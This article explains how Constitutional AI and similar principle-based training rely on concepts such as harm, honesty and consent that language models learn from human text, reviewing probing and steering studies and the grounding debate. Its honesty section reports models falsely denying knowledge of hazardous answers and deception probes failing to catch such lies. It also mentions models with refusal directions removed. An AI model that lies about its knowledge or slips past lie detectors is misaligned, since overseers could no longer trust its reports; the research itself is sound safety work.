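# Shared human concepts as a precondition for following written principles

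## What a written principle leaves its reader to supply

Principle-based training shapes an AI system's behaviour using principles, written in ordinary language, that describe how it should behave. Developers use it on large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. The model judges, revises or explains behaviour using the principles, and its output becomes further training material. The best-known form is Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in December 2022 and has used on its Claude models since 2023. The principles depend on words such as "harm", "honest" and "consent", which their writers define only partly or not at all.

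One explanation for why the method works anyway is that the model has already learned the concepts those words stand for from an enormous amount of human writing. If so, a system that learned from a game score or camera images, with no human writing, might have nothing for the words to refer to. This explanation has several parts, and any one of them could be wrong even if the others are right.

### "Choose the response that is less harmful"

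In the appendix to *Constitutional AI* (2022), the paper that introduced the method, many principles are variations on "Choose the response that is less harmful". The model must pick one of two candidate replies to a user's message. Suppose the user has asked which household chemicals make a dangerous gas when mixed. One reply lists the combinations to avoid, and the other declines to answer.

The instruction does not settle which effects count as harm. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) treats such principles as a kind of law and points out that a model could take "minimize harm" to cover only physical injury, or emotional and reputational injury as well, and could switch between the two unpredictably. Poisoning is harm on either reading, but the insult to an innocent person whom the chatbot treats as a suspect is harm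 only on the wider one. The instruction also does not specify whether to count harm to the person asking, to somebody they might poison, or to the company that runs the chatbot. And "less harmful" needs a baseline. The list adds a little danger if the user would otherwise never learn the answer, but almost none if they would look it up online a minute later, and in that case the refusal withholds a safety warning.

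Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) discuss this same question in *Claude's Constitution*, Anthropic's statement of the values and behaviour it intends for Claude. They imagine 1,000 users sending it, most of them curious or worried about safety, and conclude that Claude can probably answer. Claude should be more hesitant to give detailed step-by-step instructions for making such gases. This judgment rests on a list of considerations, including whether the harm is physical, psychological, financial or societal, and whether it falls on users, third parties, non-human beings or society. How much a harm counts depends on factors such as its probability and severity, how many people it reaches, whether the information is freely available anyway, and whether the only person at risk has consented.

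That gives far more guidance than seven words do, but it is still not a procedure. Whoever applies it must be able to recognise a psychological harm or a case of consent. Longer wording tends to leave other concepts for the reader to supply. Another principle in *Constitutional AI* is to choose the reply that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would more likely give, which helps only a reader with some idea of what wise people are like.

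He and colleagues give an example of how much the reader's contribution can matter. They put GPT-4 in charge of an imaginary elevator under Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics, the first of which forbids a robot to injure a human being or, through inaction, to let one come to harm. Earlier passengers had mentioned a lockdown during a deadly epidemic, and a couple who seemed unaware of it now asked to go to the lobby. GPT-4 decided to shut the doors and keep them inside. The wording of the law did not change, but when GPT-4 was later told that some time had passed, it let them out on the ground that further confinement risked doing more harm than good.

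The same researchers also measured disagreement between readers. They rewrote 56 principles from an earlier constitution for Claude as rules, and had five openly available language models judge whether replies in real chatbot conversations complied with each. For 20 of the 56, at least one model dissented in more than half of the cases. Even fairly consistent judges can produce that much dissent, because five independent judges who each gave the usual verdict 87 percent of the time would fail to be unanimous in half of all cases. For two rules, one of them about showing a desire solely for humanity's benefit, at least one model dissented in more than 85 percent of cases. By the same arithmetic, that corresponds to judges who each give the usual verdict only about 68 percent of the time. Some of this disagreement may be about whether such a rule applies at all to a chat about, say, spreadsheets.

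Stronger models given a more detailed text still disagreed. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) gave models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google the whole of OpenAI's Model Spec, a public description of how OpenAI's models should behave, and asked whether particular replies complied with it. Any two of the three agreed about 70 percent of the time. Their Fleiss' kappa, a measure of agreement on which 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.42. Much of the disagreement arose because the models interpreted the same principles differently. The test scenarios forced a choice between competing values, so the models would presumably disagree less about everyday requests.

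Both results show that the text alone does not determine the verdict. They do not show that the models lack a concept of harm, since people who share that concept also disagree about its edges, and much of the work of courts is settling such disagreements. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) counts the vagueness of written principles among the major unsolved problems of Constitutional AI, and proposes supplementing the principles with human decisions on concrete cases, drawn from varied contexts and cultures.

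### Language models and other learners

A language model is a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers called parameters. Given some text, it computes a probability for each possible next word or piece of a word. In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, developers feed it human text while an automatic procedure adjusts the parameters to give higher probabilities to the words that actually came next. Nobody has to label passages as harmful or honest. If the model learns something about harm, it does so because this helps it predict human writing, in which injuries lead to apologies, lawsuits and revenge.

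Post-training shapes how a pretrained model behaves by training it further, for instance on examples of good answers. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, improvements in AI capabilities increasingly come from techniques developers apply after the initial training.

One such technique is reinforcement learning, in which a system produces an action or an answer and receives a numerical reward, and training makes highly rewarded behaviour more likely. In principle-based training, the reward can come from a model's judgement of which answer better fits a principle. But reinforcement learning doesn't require language, and a program can learn a video game from the screen and the score. A reward-trained agent is one whose behaviour comes mainly from reinforcement learning, without pretraining on human text.

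A world model learns to predict what happens next in an environment, such as what a robot's camera will show after the robot's arm moves left. A world-model agent plans by comparing the predicted results of different actions, and it can do this without ever having processed a sentence.

In the sense relevant to all these systems, a concept is an internal representation that separates the cases that fall under it (its extension) from those that do not, and that the system can use to predict or choose. A system can have a concept without having a word for it or being conscious.

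### The vocabulary of Claude's constitution

In the preface to Anthropic's own document, Askell and colleagues explain why they describe Claude in terms normally reserved for people, such as "virtue" and "wisdom". They expect Claude to reason with "human concepts by default", because so much of what it learned from was written by people, and they add that encouraging some human-like qualities may be desirable. The remark concerns the terms for Claude's character, and they report no experiment to support the expectation. The web version, Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution*, still had the same sentence about human concepts in late November 2026.

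An ethical term used in the document without further specification is generally meant to "signify whatever it normally does when used in that context". According to the document, people and AI systems can act well without first settling the definition of "goodness". Both can rely on the whole human practice of using such words, arguing about them and testing them against intuitions about cases. The document does give standards by which "good" should ultimately be judged: a true, universal ethics if one exists; failing that, whatever consensus humanity's moral traditions would grow into; and failing that, the document's own ideals, refined by reflection. But these standards would only help a reader who could already tell kindness from cruelty.

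Anthropic explains honesty in more detail because it wants Claude to meet a different standard from the ordinary one. Claude should not tell even the white lies that many people approve of. Anthropic describes deception as an attempt to create false beliefs that a person has not consented to, and would not consent to if they understood what was happening. It also distinguishes sincere assertions from performative ones, such as lines in a role-play, which both sides know are not the speaker's own views. These clarifications are useful, but they rely on the words "belief" and "consent", which the reader must also already understand.

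This reliance on the reader has grown. In the post that announced the document, Anthropic describes its previous constitution as a list of standalone principles. It says it changed this approach because a model can apply broad principles in new situations only if it understands why its developers want certain behaviour. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, from October 2026, similarly reorganises the company's guidance around five values, including harm minimization. OpenAI's reason is that models need to understand human intentions and values when their instructions do not address a situation.

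### Having a concept, connecting a word to it, being moved by it

In *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz imagines a rock with "DO THE RIGHT THING" written on it. He remarks that if you understood the words well enough, you would need no other rules, and you would not need the rock either. He is right about what the text and the reader each contribute, but he treats three abilities as one, when a reader can have one without the others.

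The reader of a written principle must have the concepts it uses, which means sorting cases roughly as people do and being able to use the result. The reader must also connect each word to the right concept, so that "harm" on the page brings the right representation into play. *Concept Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2024) argues that AI systems and people must share concepts before they can share values. It cites an image classifier that had learned a usable category, the snow in the background of wolf photographs, but attached the label "wolf" to it.

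The philosopher W. V. O. Quine imagined a linguist who hears a native speaker call out "gavagai" while pointing at a rabbit. The word might mean "rabbit", "undetached rabbit part" or "rabbit at a moment", and nothing in the speaker's behaviour rules out any of these. Concepts can also depend on words. In the psychologist Susan Carey's theory, children first learn some words as near-empty placeholders and fill them with meaning later.

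*Being moved by the concept* means that classifying an act as harmful changes what the system does. This is separate from understanding a concept and applying it correctly, since a swindler can do both with honesty and still cheat. Mowshowitz's rock is unnecessary only for someone who understands what the right thing is and is already inclined to do it.

### The argument and what would count against it

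The explanation of why principle-based training works, together with its consequence for other agents, comes to this:

1. A written principle guides only a reader who has the concepts it names.
2. Pretraining on human text supplies a language model with those concepts.
3. Training on principles selects and strengthens concepts that the model already has, more than it creates new ones.
4. So an agent without those concepts would need them from another source before the principle could guide it.

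An example from Rane and colleagues makes the opening premise plausible. Young children who watch someone pour juice from a short, wide glass into a tall, thin one believe there is now more juice, because they lack the adult concept of volume. A child told to share the juice equally will still act on the instruction, perhaps by filling differently shaped glasses to the same height. Similarly, a reader who lacks the concept a principle relies on may apply a related one, and nobody will notice in easy cases, where both concepts give the same result.

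The premise that a system needs the relevant concepts to follow a written principle risks being true by definition. If any system that sorts cases correctly and acts on the result counts as having the concept, no observation could refute the premise. It can be tested only because "concept" here means an internal representation common to the many cases. Researchers look for such representations with probes, which are simple classifiers trained on a network's internal activations. A system that reliably followed a principle in unfamiliar situations, but whose internals held only unrelated cues, would be evidence against the premise.

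*Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI* (Kundu, Bai and colleagues, 2023) provides early evidence that pretraining supplies the concepts. The researchers replaced a list of principles with, roughly, "do what's best for humanity". The model that compared pairs of answers against this principle had been pretrained but not fine-tuned, so what it brought to the judgement came largely from human text. A scoring model with 175 billion parameters, trained on such comparisons, detected harmful replies better than one trained on human judgements of helpfulness and harmlessness.

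However, the single principle worked adequately only at the largest model size, so exposure to human text alone was not sufficient. Kundu and colleagues also warn that the interpretation of "good for humanity" will be culture-bound and presumably depends in some complex way on the distribution of the pretraining data. A model may therefore learn one or more concepts of harm without learning the one the principle's writer had in mind.

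If pretrained models sorted cases by surface cues, flagging surgery as harmful because of the knife and missing a cruel act described in mild words, that would be strong evidence against the claim. So would finding that a usable representation of harm appears only after post-training. The disagreements that He, Zhang and their colleagues measured can't settle this, because all of their judges had been through post-training.

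The least secure premise is that principles mostly select among concepts the network already has. The argument for it is that connecting an existing representation to the network's output is a smaller change than building a new one, and training tends to make the smaller change. But Anthropic describes Claude using the constitution to generate many kinds of training data, including material that explains it, conversations in which it might be relevant, responses in line with it and rankings of responses. The more of this data there is, the less one can assume that training only selects among existing concepts. The ban on white lies would be a fair test, because it sets a stricter standard than many people live by. The premise would be seriously weakened if a model learned a principle built on an invented concept, with no counterpart in human writing, as quickly as one about ordinary harm.

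The conclusion follows from the opening premise alone, because if only those who have the concepts can follow the principle, an agent without them must get them somewhere. The middle premises explain why language models are in a better position. The conclusion matters in practice if reward-trained agents and world-model agents lack concepts such as harm, which is an empirical question. If one of these agents, trained only on reward or prediction, turned out to have an internal category covering roughly the same cases as "harm", the inference would still be valid but would not apply to that agent. It would need only the word and a reason to act on it.

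## How language models acquire moral concepts from text

Pretraining reinforces anything that improves a language model's predictions of the next word, and moral distinctions often do. In a story where Tom drives off in his neighbour's car, the word "police" is more likely to appear if he took the car without permission than if she lent it to him. Similarly, what follows "He told her the brakes were fine" depends on whether he had already found the leak.

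For each word, the training procedure computes a loss of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the word that came next, and it adjusts the parameters to lower the average loss. Suppose that "police" and "thanks" are the only possible next words and that each follows half of all such stories. A model that ignores permission can do no better than give each word a probability of 0.5, for a loss of 0.69. A model that gives the right word a probability of 0.9 because it takes permission into account has a loss of 0.11. The same distinction lowers the loss on stories about surgery, trespass and borrowed diaries.

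Because of this, a model will probably learn something about permission, but it could learn a separate rule of thumb for each kind of story. A single representation for all of them would use less of the network and help with unfamiliar stories, so training somewhat favors one. Researchers have to examine the model's internals to find out whether it formed one.

### Finding a direction with a probe

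When a language model processes a text, each layer computes a long list of numbers, called activations, for every word or piece of a word. Each list is a point in a space with hundreds or thousands of dimensions. If the points for texts about cruelty tend to lie in one region and those for neutral texts in another, the arrow from the neutral region to the cruelty region is a direction for cruelty.

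A probe learns such a direction from labelled examples. *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (2026) describes probes for six "moral foundations", psychologists' categories such as care versus harm and fairness versus cheating. The researchers run moral sentences and matched neutral ones through a model and average the activations for each sentence into one list of 2,048 numbers. The probe multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results, and a high total means "moral". Training changes only the probe's weights, not the language model. The researchers then test whether the probe can sort sentences that were not among its examples.

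Researchers can sometimes find a useful direction in a model's activations with almost no labels. In *Uncovering Latent Human Wellbeing in LLM Embeddings*, Freire, Tan and Emmons (2023) used pairs of everyday scenarios, such as a new toothbrush with soft bristles and one whose bristles hurt the gums. They took the single direction along which an OpenAI model's activations for the pairs varied most, and used human judgments only to learn which end was the pleasant one. In the best setting they tried, this direction identified the more pleasant scenario 73.7 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. BERT-large, an older language model, reached 74.6 percent after training on the whole labelled dataset.

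Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei (2026) elicited moral judgments from four models that had no post-training in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models*. When they directly asked whether claims such as "It's polite to quit a job with no notice" were true, one of the models barely beat chance. But pretraining teaches a model to continue text, not to answer questions, so a wrong answer doesn't show that the model lacks the concept. They therefore used an algorithm to search for a set of true-or-false labels for all the claims in which the model assigned each label a high probability given the others and no two labels contradicted each other. These labels matched human judgments at least 81 percent of the time for every model.

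On a second benchmark, this method raised the accuracy of the 7-billion-parameter Mistral model from 67 to 96 percent on commonsense morality, but only from 49 to 60 percent on judging which of two experiences is more pleasant. Both benchmarks have been public for years, so the models' pretraining data may have included some of the answers.

### Bombs, bread and full stops

A probe trained to separate harmful requests from harmless ones learns whatever differences its examples contain, including ones unrelated to harm. Llorente-Saguer (2026) points out in *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* that the harmful requests in one popular dataset all end with a full stop, while most of the harmless requests in another do not. A classifier could tell the two sets apart almost perfectly by punctuation alone.

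In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained probes that identified harmful requests with more than 98 percent accuracy on data like their training data. On harmful requests from two other datasets, accuracy fell below 45 percent for every model and sometimes to zero. The researchers then had GPT-4o replace the harmful content of requests while keeping their structure, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes still classified most of these requests as harmful. When GPT-4o also changed the phrasing, the probes classified most of the requests correctly. On the original data, a classifier that only counted words and short phrases, without using a language model, did almost as well as the probes.

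Maruyama and Pace, in *Harmfulness directions in Olmo*, found that this problem exists before training begins. They extracted directions for harmfulness from 39 saved versions of Olmo 3 7B, an open language model, from throughout its training. Near the start, when the parameters were still random, the directions already separated harmful from harmless requests very well. A random network has learned nothing about harm, so the directions must have reflected the wording of the requests. On the bomb-and-bread pairs, however, the random network scored near chance, and later versions scored progressively higher. This improvement is much better evidence of a learned concept than a high score from a finished model.

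Llorente-Saguer removed the punctuation, fitted a direction to 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests, and tested it on other datasets, which included harmless requests that look dangerous. Across 12 small models, four of them without post-training, the direction ranked a harmful request above a harmless one about 98 percent of the time. With a threshold strict enough to flag only 1 percent of harmless requests, it caught about 80 percent of the harmful ones. These tests did not include matched pairs like the bomb and the bread, so differences in wording may still have helped separate the requests.

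Harm also doesn't seem to have a single direction. Llorente-Saguer read the activations in two different ways and obtained two directions about 73 degrees apart, where 90 degrees would mean no overlap. Both detected harmful requests well. Maruyama and Pace found that in Olmo, the directions for violence and non-violent crime stayed close to a general direction for harm, while the direction for privacy violations stayed far from it. A model with this structure might apply "less harmful" more reliably to threats than to leaked medical records.

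### Steering

A probe can find information that the network never uses. To test whether a direction affects behaviour, researchers steer the model by adding a multiple of the direction to its activations while it produces text. The list of activations h becomes h + αv, where v is the direction and α sets how much of it is added.

An early example involves toxicity, meaning insulting, hateful or obscene language. In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) trained a probe to detect toxic comments from the activations of GPT-2 medium, a small pretrained model. The probe was 94 percent accurate. When they subtracted its direction from the activations as the model continued prompts that usually led to toxic text, the average toxicity score fell from 0.453 to 0.245. The model became only slightly worse at predicting ordinary text.

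The best direction for detecting a concept often differs from the best one for steering. Suppose one number in the activations is higher for true statements but also rises with sentence length, which a second number records. A good probe subtracts the second from the first to cancel the effect of length. Steering along that direction would change the network's record of length as well as truth. Subtracting the average activations for false statements from the average for true ones gives a simpler direction without this correction.

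Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, compared a range of directions between these extremes. Each direction is proportional to (Σ + λI)⁻¹Δμ, where Δμ is the difference between the averages, Σ describes how activations vary within each group, and I is the identity matrix. The correction for this variation is strong when λ is small and fades as λ grows, eventually leaving just Δμ. For truthfulness and sentiment, the best direction for steering was closer to Δμ than the best direction for detection in 59 of 60 combinations of model, layer and concept. A model may therefore use a concept even when steering with a probe's direction fails. Successful steering doesn't prove that the model uses the concept either, because steering can force activations into patterns that never occur normally.

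In Olmo, directions from the earliest stages of pretraining made the finished model incoherent or had no reliable effect. Directions from about 100,000 training steps onward predictably changed how often it refused requests, and those from after post-training had a much stronger effect. Pretraining seems to have produced a usable representation of harmfulness, and post-training connected it more closely to refusal.

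### Harmfulness and refusal

Because developers train chatbots to refuse harmful requests, a direction in a model's activations that makes it refuse might represent harm or only refusal. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) found a direction for each in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*. The harmfulness direction comes from the activations at the last word of the user's request, and the refusal direction from slightly later, after the formatting markers that end the user's turn.

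Steering along either direction can make a model refuse a harmless request, so the researchers needed a test in which the two would have opposite effects. They added the question "Could this user prompt cause harm?" to harmless requests and told the model to answer "No" or "Certainly". Normally it answered "No". Steering along the harmfulness direction changed the answer to "Certainly", but steering along the refusal direction mostly left it at "No".

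A commenter objected that "No" is an answer here, not a refusal. The researchers agreed that the refusal direction may simply make words typical of refusals more likely. Even then, the harmfulness direction would still be the one that changes the model's judgment of the request.

All of their models had been through post-training, so these results alone can't show where the representation of harm came from. Llorente-Saguer's results help here, because probes also detected harmful requests in versions without post-training. They worked on the ordinary chat versions too, and on four of the 12 models from which other developers had removed the refusal direction. Models can therefore represent harm without refusing, which matters when a model has a concept but fails to apply it.

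### Honesty

The evidence for a concept of honesty is weaker. Lying means asserting something one believes to be false, so a direction for true statements is not enough to show that a model has the concept, and even those directions have been unreliable. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that early probes for truth failed on statements containing a negation, which suggested that they had learned something that only correlated with truth in their training data.

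*The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz et al., 2026) studies cases in which a lie and an honest answer are the same sentence. For example, a model asked whether it knows the answer to a hazardous question may write "I do not know the answer", which is a lie only if it does know. The researchers first tested a direction in the model's activations that many would expect to capture deception. They computed it by subtracting the average activations when the model played honest characters from the average when it played deceptive ones. On identical sentences, this direction distinguished lies from honest answers no better than random directions did in two of the four models. It mostly tracked the wording of denials.

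They also built a direction by writing the same denial after 60 questions the model could answer and 60 that nobody could, then comparing the activations. This direction separated lies from honest denials in two models and narrowly in a third, but failed in the fourth. None of the six detectors they tested across the benchmark detected half of the lies at a threshold that flagged 1 percent of honest answers.

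Steering results for honesty also conflict. *Rift* (2026) reports a direction that separates lies from honest answers well but is almost useless for steering. Adding it to the activations of a model with 1.5 billion parameters did not produce coherent lies, and subtracting it from deceptive replies failed to restore the truth in all eight attempts. The direction was a difference between averages, the kind Sadeghi and Becker found better for steering, so a poor choice of direction doesn't easily explain the failure.

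*Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) spread the steering across many layers and increased honesty in six of seven models. It measured honesty by comparing a model's assertions under pressure with its answers to neutral questions. Models evidently represent things relevant to honesty, but researchers have not found a single representation of lying that applies to different kinds of lies.

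### Adding 4chan to the pretraining text

These experiments mostly examine existing models. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) changed the pretraining data, which tests more directly whether human text supplies a concept. Developers commonly filter toxic text out of pretraining data. Li and colleagues suspected that this filtering leaves the model with a poor representation of toxicity and so makes toxic behaviour harder to control.

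Their reasoning starts from the fact that a network has to represent far more features than it has dimensions. In a space with M dimensions, at most M directions can all be perpendicular to one another, so any further ones must overlap with them. The researchers define the entanglement of a feature as its largest overlap with any other feature:

Eᵢ = max |vᵢ · vⱼ|, over all j ≠ i

Here vᵢ is the direction of feature i, with a length of 1. The value is 0 if the direction is perpendicular to all others and 1 if it lies along the same line as another. Opposite directions count as fully entangled because pushing along one always changes the other. When entanglement is high, suppressing toxicity might also suppress medical vocabulary, for example.

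With N features in M dimensions, the largest entanglement is at least √((N − M) / ((N − 1)M)). For three features in a plane, this minimum is 0.5, reached when their lines are 60 degrees apart.

Li and colleagues first trained a tiny language model with only four dimensions on artificial sequences. Three sources generated the sequences from the same four symbols, each using different rules, which gave 12 features. For 12 features in four dimensions, the formula gives a minimum average entanglement of about 0.43. When one source contributed little data, its features were more entangled than the others. As its share grew, their entanglement fell towards the average for the other features, around 0.8, which was still far above the minimum.

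The researchers then pretrained versions of Olmo-1B, a model with about a billion parameters. All versions received the same amount of C4, a filtered collection of web text. The researchers added text from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abusive posts, in proportions from 0 to 25 percent, and trained two models on each mixture. Because the amount of C4 stayed constant, the total training text grew with the proportion of 4chan text, from 20.1 billion to 25.7 billion words and word pieces.

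To see how well the models represented toxicity, the researchers trained a probe on each of the models' 384 attention heads, the components that carry information between words. The probes had to classify 8,960 short texts that people had rated for toxicity. Average accuracy was between 0.67 and 1.18 percentage points higher in the model trained with 25 percent 4chan text than in the clean model. The gain was small, but more heads reached high accuracy, and the researchers later used those heads for steering. They calculated entanglement only in the tiny model, so the claim that toxicity was less entangled in Olmo-1B is an inference from the probes and from how the models responded to control.

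They tested that control with steering at three strengths and with a written instruction to keep all outputs "respectful, unbiased, and free from toxic content". An automated detector scored the toxicity of the models' continuations of two prompt sets, ToxiGen and Real Toxicity Prompts, from 0 to 100. The last column gives the loss on ordinary web text, and higher loss means more damage to the model's general ability.

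| Pretraining text | Control | ToxiGen | Real Toxicity Prompts | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | None | 41.40 | 31.15 | 2.60 |
| Clean | Written instruction | 32.12 | 31.00 | 2.62 |
| Clean | Weak steering | 36.30 | 24.83 | 2.63 |
| Clean | Medium steering | 28.31 | 20.41 | 2.72 |
| Clean | Strong steering | 19.82 | 13.33 | 2.88 |
| 10% 4chan | None | 49.50 | 46.08 | 2.62 |
| 10% 4chan | Written instruction | 29.07 | 24.84 | 2.62 |
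| 10% 4chan | Weak steering | 16.25 | 20.09 | 2.65 |
| 10% 4chan | Medium steering | 8.19 | 14.28 | 2.85 |
| 10% 4chan | Strong steering | 2.63 | 7.11 | 3.23 |

The result most relevant to principle-based training is that the written instruction had more effect on the model trained on more of what it forbids. On Real Toxicity Prompts, the instruction nearly halved the toxicity score of the model trained on 4chan but made almost no difference to the clean model. The 4chan model started out more toxic than the clean model and ended up less toxic.

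The difference looks even larger with steering, but part of it comes from greater damage to the model. Medium steering of the 4chan model and strong steering of the clean one did about equal damage, with losses of 2.85 and 2.88. In that comparison, the 4chan model was much less toxic on ToxiGen (8.19 against 19.82) but slightly more toxic on Real Toxicity Prompts (14.28 against 13.33). With weak steering, the 4chan model was less toxic than the clean one on both benchmarks, at almost the same loss.

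When 4chan text made up more than 10 percent of the training data, steering became less effective again, though the models still ended up less toxic than the clean one. The 4chan text also helped with preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse answers. After preference training, the clean model scored 38.86 for toxicity on ToxiGen, and the model with 10 percent 4chan text scored 27.45.

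This is good evidence that pretraining text affects how well a later instruction works. It also suggests that a model needs examples of bad behaviour as well as good to learn the difference. It doesn't show that a model trained without the bad examples lacks the concept altogether, since steering also worked on the clean model.

It is also unclear how far the result extends. All the toxic text came from 4chan, which has its own slang, so the models may have learned to recognise and avoid the forum's style as much as toxicity. Toxicity also has a distinctive vocabulary, whereas people can lie or ignore a refusal in polite language. Models with a billion parameters are small by current standards, and entanglement may be less of a problem in larger ones because they have more dimensions. Model size also affects how well models correct themselves when asked to follow a moral instruction.

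### Consent

Researchers have tested how models judge consent far less often than they have tested truthfulness or harmfulness. *The Generative Reasonable Person* (2025) tests it by repeating an experiment by the legal scholar Roseanna Sommers on how people judge consent that was given because of a lie. The lie can concern terms that matter to the victim, such as the price of an operation, or the basic nature of what they are agreeing to, such as which operation it is. Sommers found that people see more consent when the lie concerns the terms, even when they think this lie would matter more to the victim, which is the opposite of what legal doctrine would suggest.

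Seven of eight models reproduced both parts of this pattern. They can't have got it by repeating legal doctrine, so they may have learned the ordinary concept from how people write about agreement and deception. Their training text may also have included descriptions of Sommers's findings. The experiment only compared the models' answers with people's. It did not test whether a single internal representation of consent produces the models' answers, which probes and steering might show. This is a serious gap because consent appears in many written principles, including Anthropic's definition of deception.

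### The objection that text has no contact with the world

Some critics would say that none of these experiments can show that a model has a concept of harm, because text alone cannot give words their meaning. In 1990, the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad compared learning meaning from symbols alone to learning Chinese from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese, where each definition leads only to more Chinese words. He called the question of how symbols come to mean anything the symbol grounding problem. Trott's *Humans, LLMs, and the symbol grounding problem (pt. 1)* describes language models as close to the standard example of this problem, because they represent words by the other words that occur with them.

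The computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller developed the objection in 2020 with a story about an octopus. Two people on separate islands send each other messages through an undersea cable. The octopus taps the cable, learns to predict the replies, and eventually takes the place of one of the islanders. It handles small talk well. But when the other islander reports that a bear is attacking and asks how to build a weapon from sticks, the octopus can't give a useful answer because it has never encountered a bear or a stick. Bender and Koller argue that meaning connects language to something outside it, so a system trained only on language cannot learn meaning.

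One reply is that much of a word's meaning lies in its relations to other words and ideas. Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill defended this view for language models in 2022. The view is most plausible for abstract concepts such as permission. Understanding permission largely means knowing that it distinguishes a guest from a trespasser, that the person who gave it can withdraw it, and that a threat invalidates it, all of which people have written about at length.

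Another reply appeals to the community that uses the word. Someone who cannot tell an elm from a beech can still talk about elms, because other speakers can tell them apart. Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen have argued that a language model's words might refer to things in the same way, through the people who wrote its training text. That would help explain how a model's word "harm" could be about harm. But a reader of written principles also needs to recognise which cases involve harm, and this kind of reference would not make the model any better at that, just as it does not help the speaker pick out an elm.

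On that practical question, the octopus story is a poor guide to current models. They are trained on far more text than two islanders' messages, including much about bears and sticks, and they can give sensible advice in situations that nobody has described. Bender and Koller could accept this and still deny that the models grasp meaning, but for following principles, it is enough for a concept to be a representation that sorts new cases correctly and guides choices. Many recent models also train on images. According to *Do Multimodal Large Language Models and Humans Ground Language Similarly?* (Jones, Bergen and Trott, 2024), this may help to ground their words, although it is unclear whether they combine words and images as people do.

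If the objection is right, models should do worst on the parts of concepts that people learn through their bodies. In *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025) had GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and two Google models rate about 4,442 words and compared the ratings with those of thousands of people. Some ratings covered emotion and other features not tied to a particular sense, such as how exciting a flower is. Others covered how much people experience a flower by smelling it or by moving the torso.

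The researchers checked whether a model's ratings differed more from a person's than two people's ratings differed from each other. GPT-4 matched people by this measure on all seven features not tied to the senses or movement, but on only four of six sensory features and two of five movement features. The other three models matched people on some of the first seven features and on none of the sensory or movement features. Models trained on images came closer to people on visual features, though GPT-4 differs from GPT-3.5 in more than its access to images. Xu and colleagues also note that people blind from birth can have colour concepts much like sighted people's, so even sensory concepts don't always require the relevant sense.

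This is fairly encouraging for moral concepts. Models learn the emotional side of a word like "harm" well from text. They are more likely to go wrong when a judgment depends on bodily effects that people rarely write down because everyone already knows them, such as how tight a grip hurts.

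## How training on written principles uses those concepts

In the original Constitutional AI experiments, people wrote the principles and a few worked examples, but they did not label any replies as harmful.

Anthropic began with a model it had trained only to be helpful, which often complied with harmful requests. The largest version had 52 billion parameters.

### A neighbour's wifi, from draft to reward

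In one example from *Constitutional AI*, a user asks for help hacking into a neighbour's wifi. The model's draft reply, written before any principle is applied, recommends an app that it made up.

The developers then tell the model to identify ways in which its reply is "harmful, unethical, racist, sexist, toxic, dangerous, or illegal". The model answers that hacking into someone's wifi invades their privacy and may be illegal. The instruction mentions neither wifi nor privacy, so the model must already have a concept of harm that includes using a neighbour's network without permission, even though nobody is physically hurt.

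Next, the model rewrites the reply to remove the harmful content. The new version advises against hacking, for the same two reasons. The model needs the concept of harm here too, but a model that can spot harm in a finished reply may still fail to write a harmless one. It might remove the mention of the app and explain how to guess the password instead.

The developers ran four rounds of critique and revision on each of 182,831 requests, choosing one of 16 principles at random for each round. Some principles are broad, while others are about whether a reply suits young children or resembles what a sensitive friend or therapist might say.

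The critiques were often wrong. In a similar example about shoplifting, the model had already revised its reply to advise against theft and suggest food banks, but a critique then objected that talk of illegality might be too intense for young children. The revisions were still generally less harmful than the drafts. Small models benefited from writing a critique first, but large models did about as well without one. A large model can evidently apply a principle without first explaining well how it applies, so its written critiques are a poor guide to what it understands.

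The developers then fine-tune a pretrained model, which means training it further on chosen examples. Each example pairs an original request with a revised reply and leaves out the principle and the critique. The wifi example doesn't show which feature of the reply matters, since it fits both "don't help people intrude on their neighbours" and "don't discuss wifi". Which rule the model learns depends on the other examples and on the categories it already has. If it already represents intrusion as a single category, that category will fit examples about wifi, diaries and locked doors.

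In the second stage, the fine-tuned model writes two replies to each request, and a separate feedback model judges which is better. The feedback model receives the conversation, a principle and the two replies, labelled A and B, and gives a probability for each letter as the answer. Suppose it gives A, which declines to help, a probability of 0.6, and B, which declines but still names the app, a probability of 0.2. Dividing each by their sum gives 0.75 and 0.25, which serve as the label for the pair. The feedback model in the main experiments, like the judge in Kundu and colleagues' later experiment, had no post-training, so it relied on concepts from pretraining, though its prompt included a few worked examples of the task.

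A preference model then learns from these labels to give each reply a score. In the usual form of such models, the probability that A is better is

P(A better than B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s_A − s_B))

where s_A and s_B are the two scores. A label of 0.75 therefore asks for a gap of ln 3, or about 1.1. Finally, reinforcement learning uses the score as a reward and trains the chatbot to write replies that score highly. The preference model also learned from 135,296 human comparisons of helpfulness, so Constitutional AI replaced human judgments only for harm.

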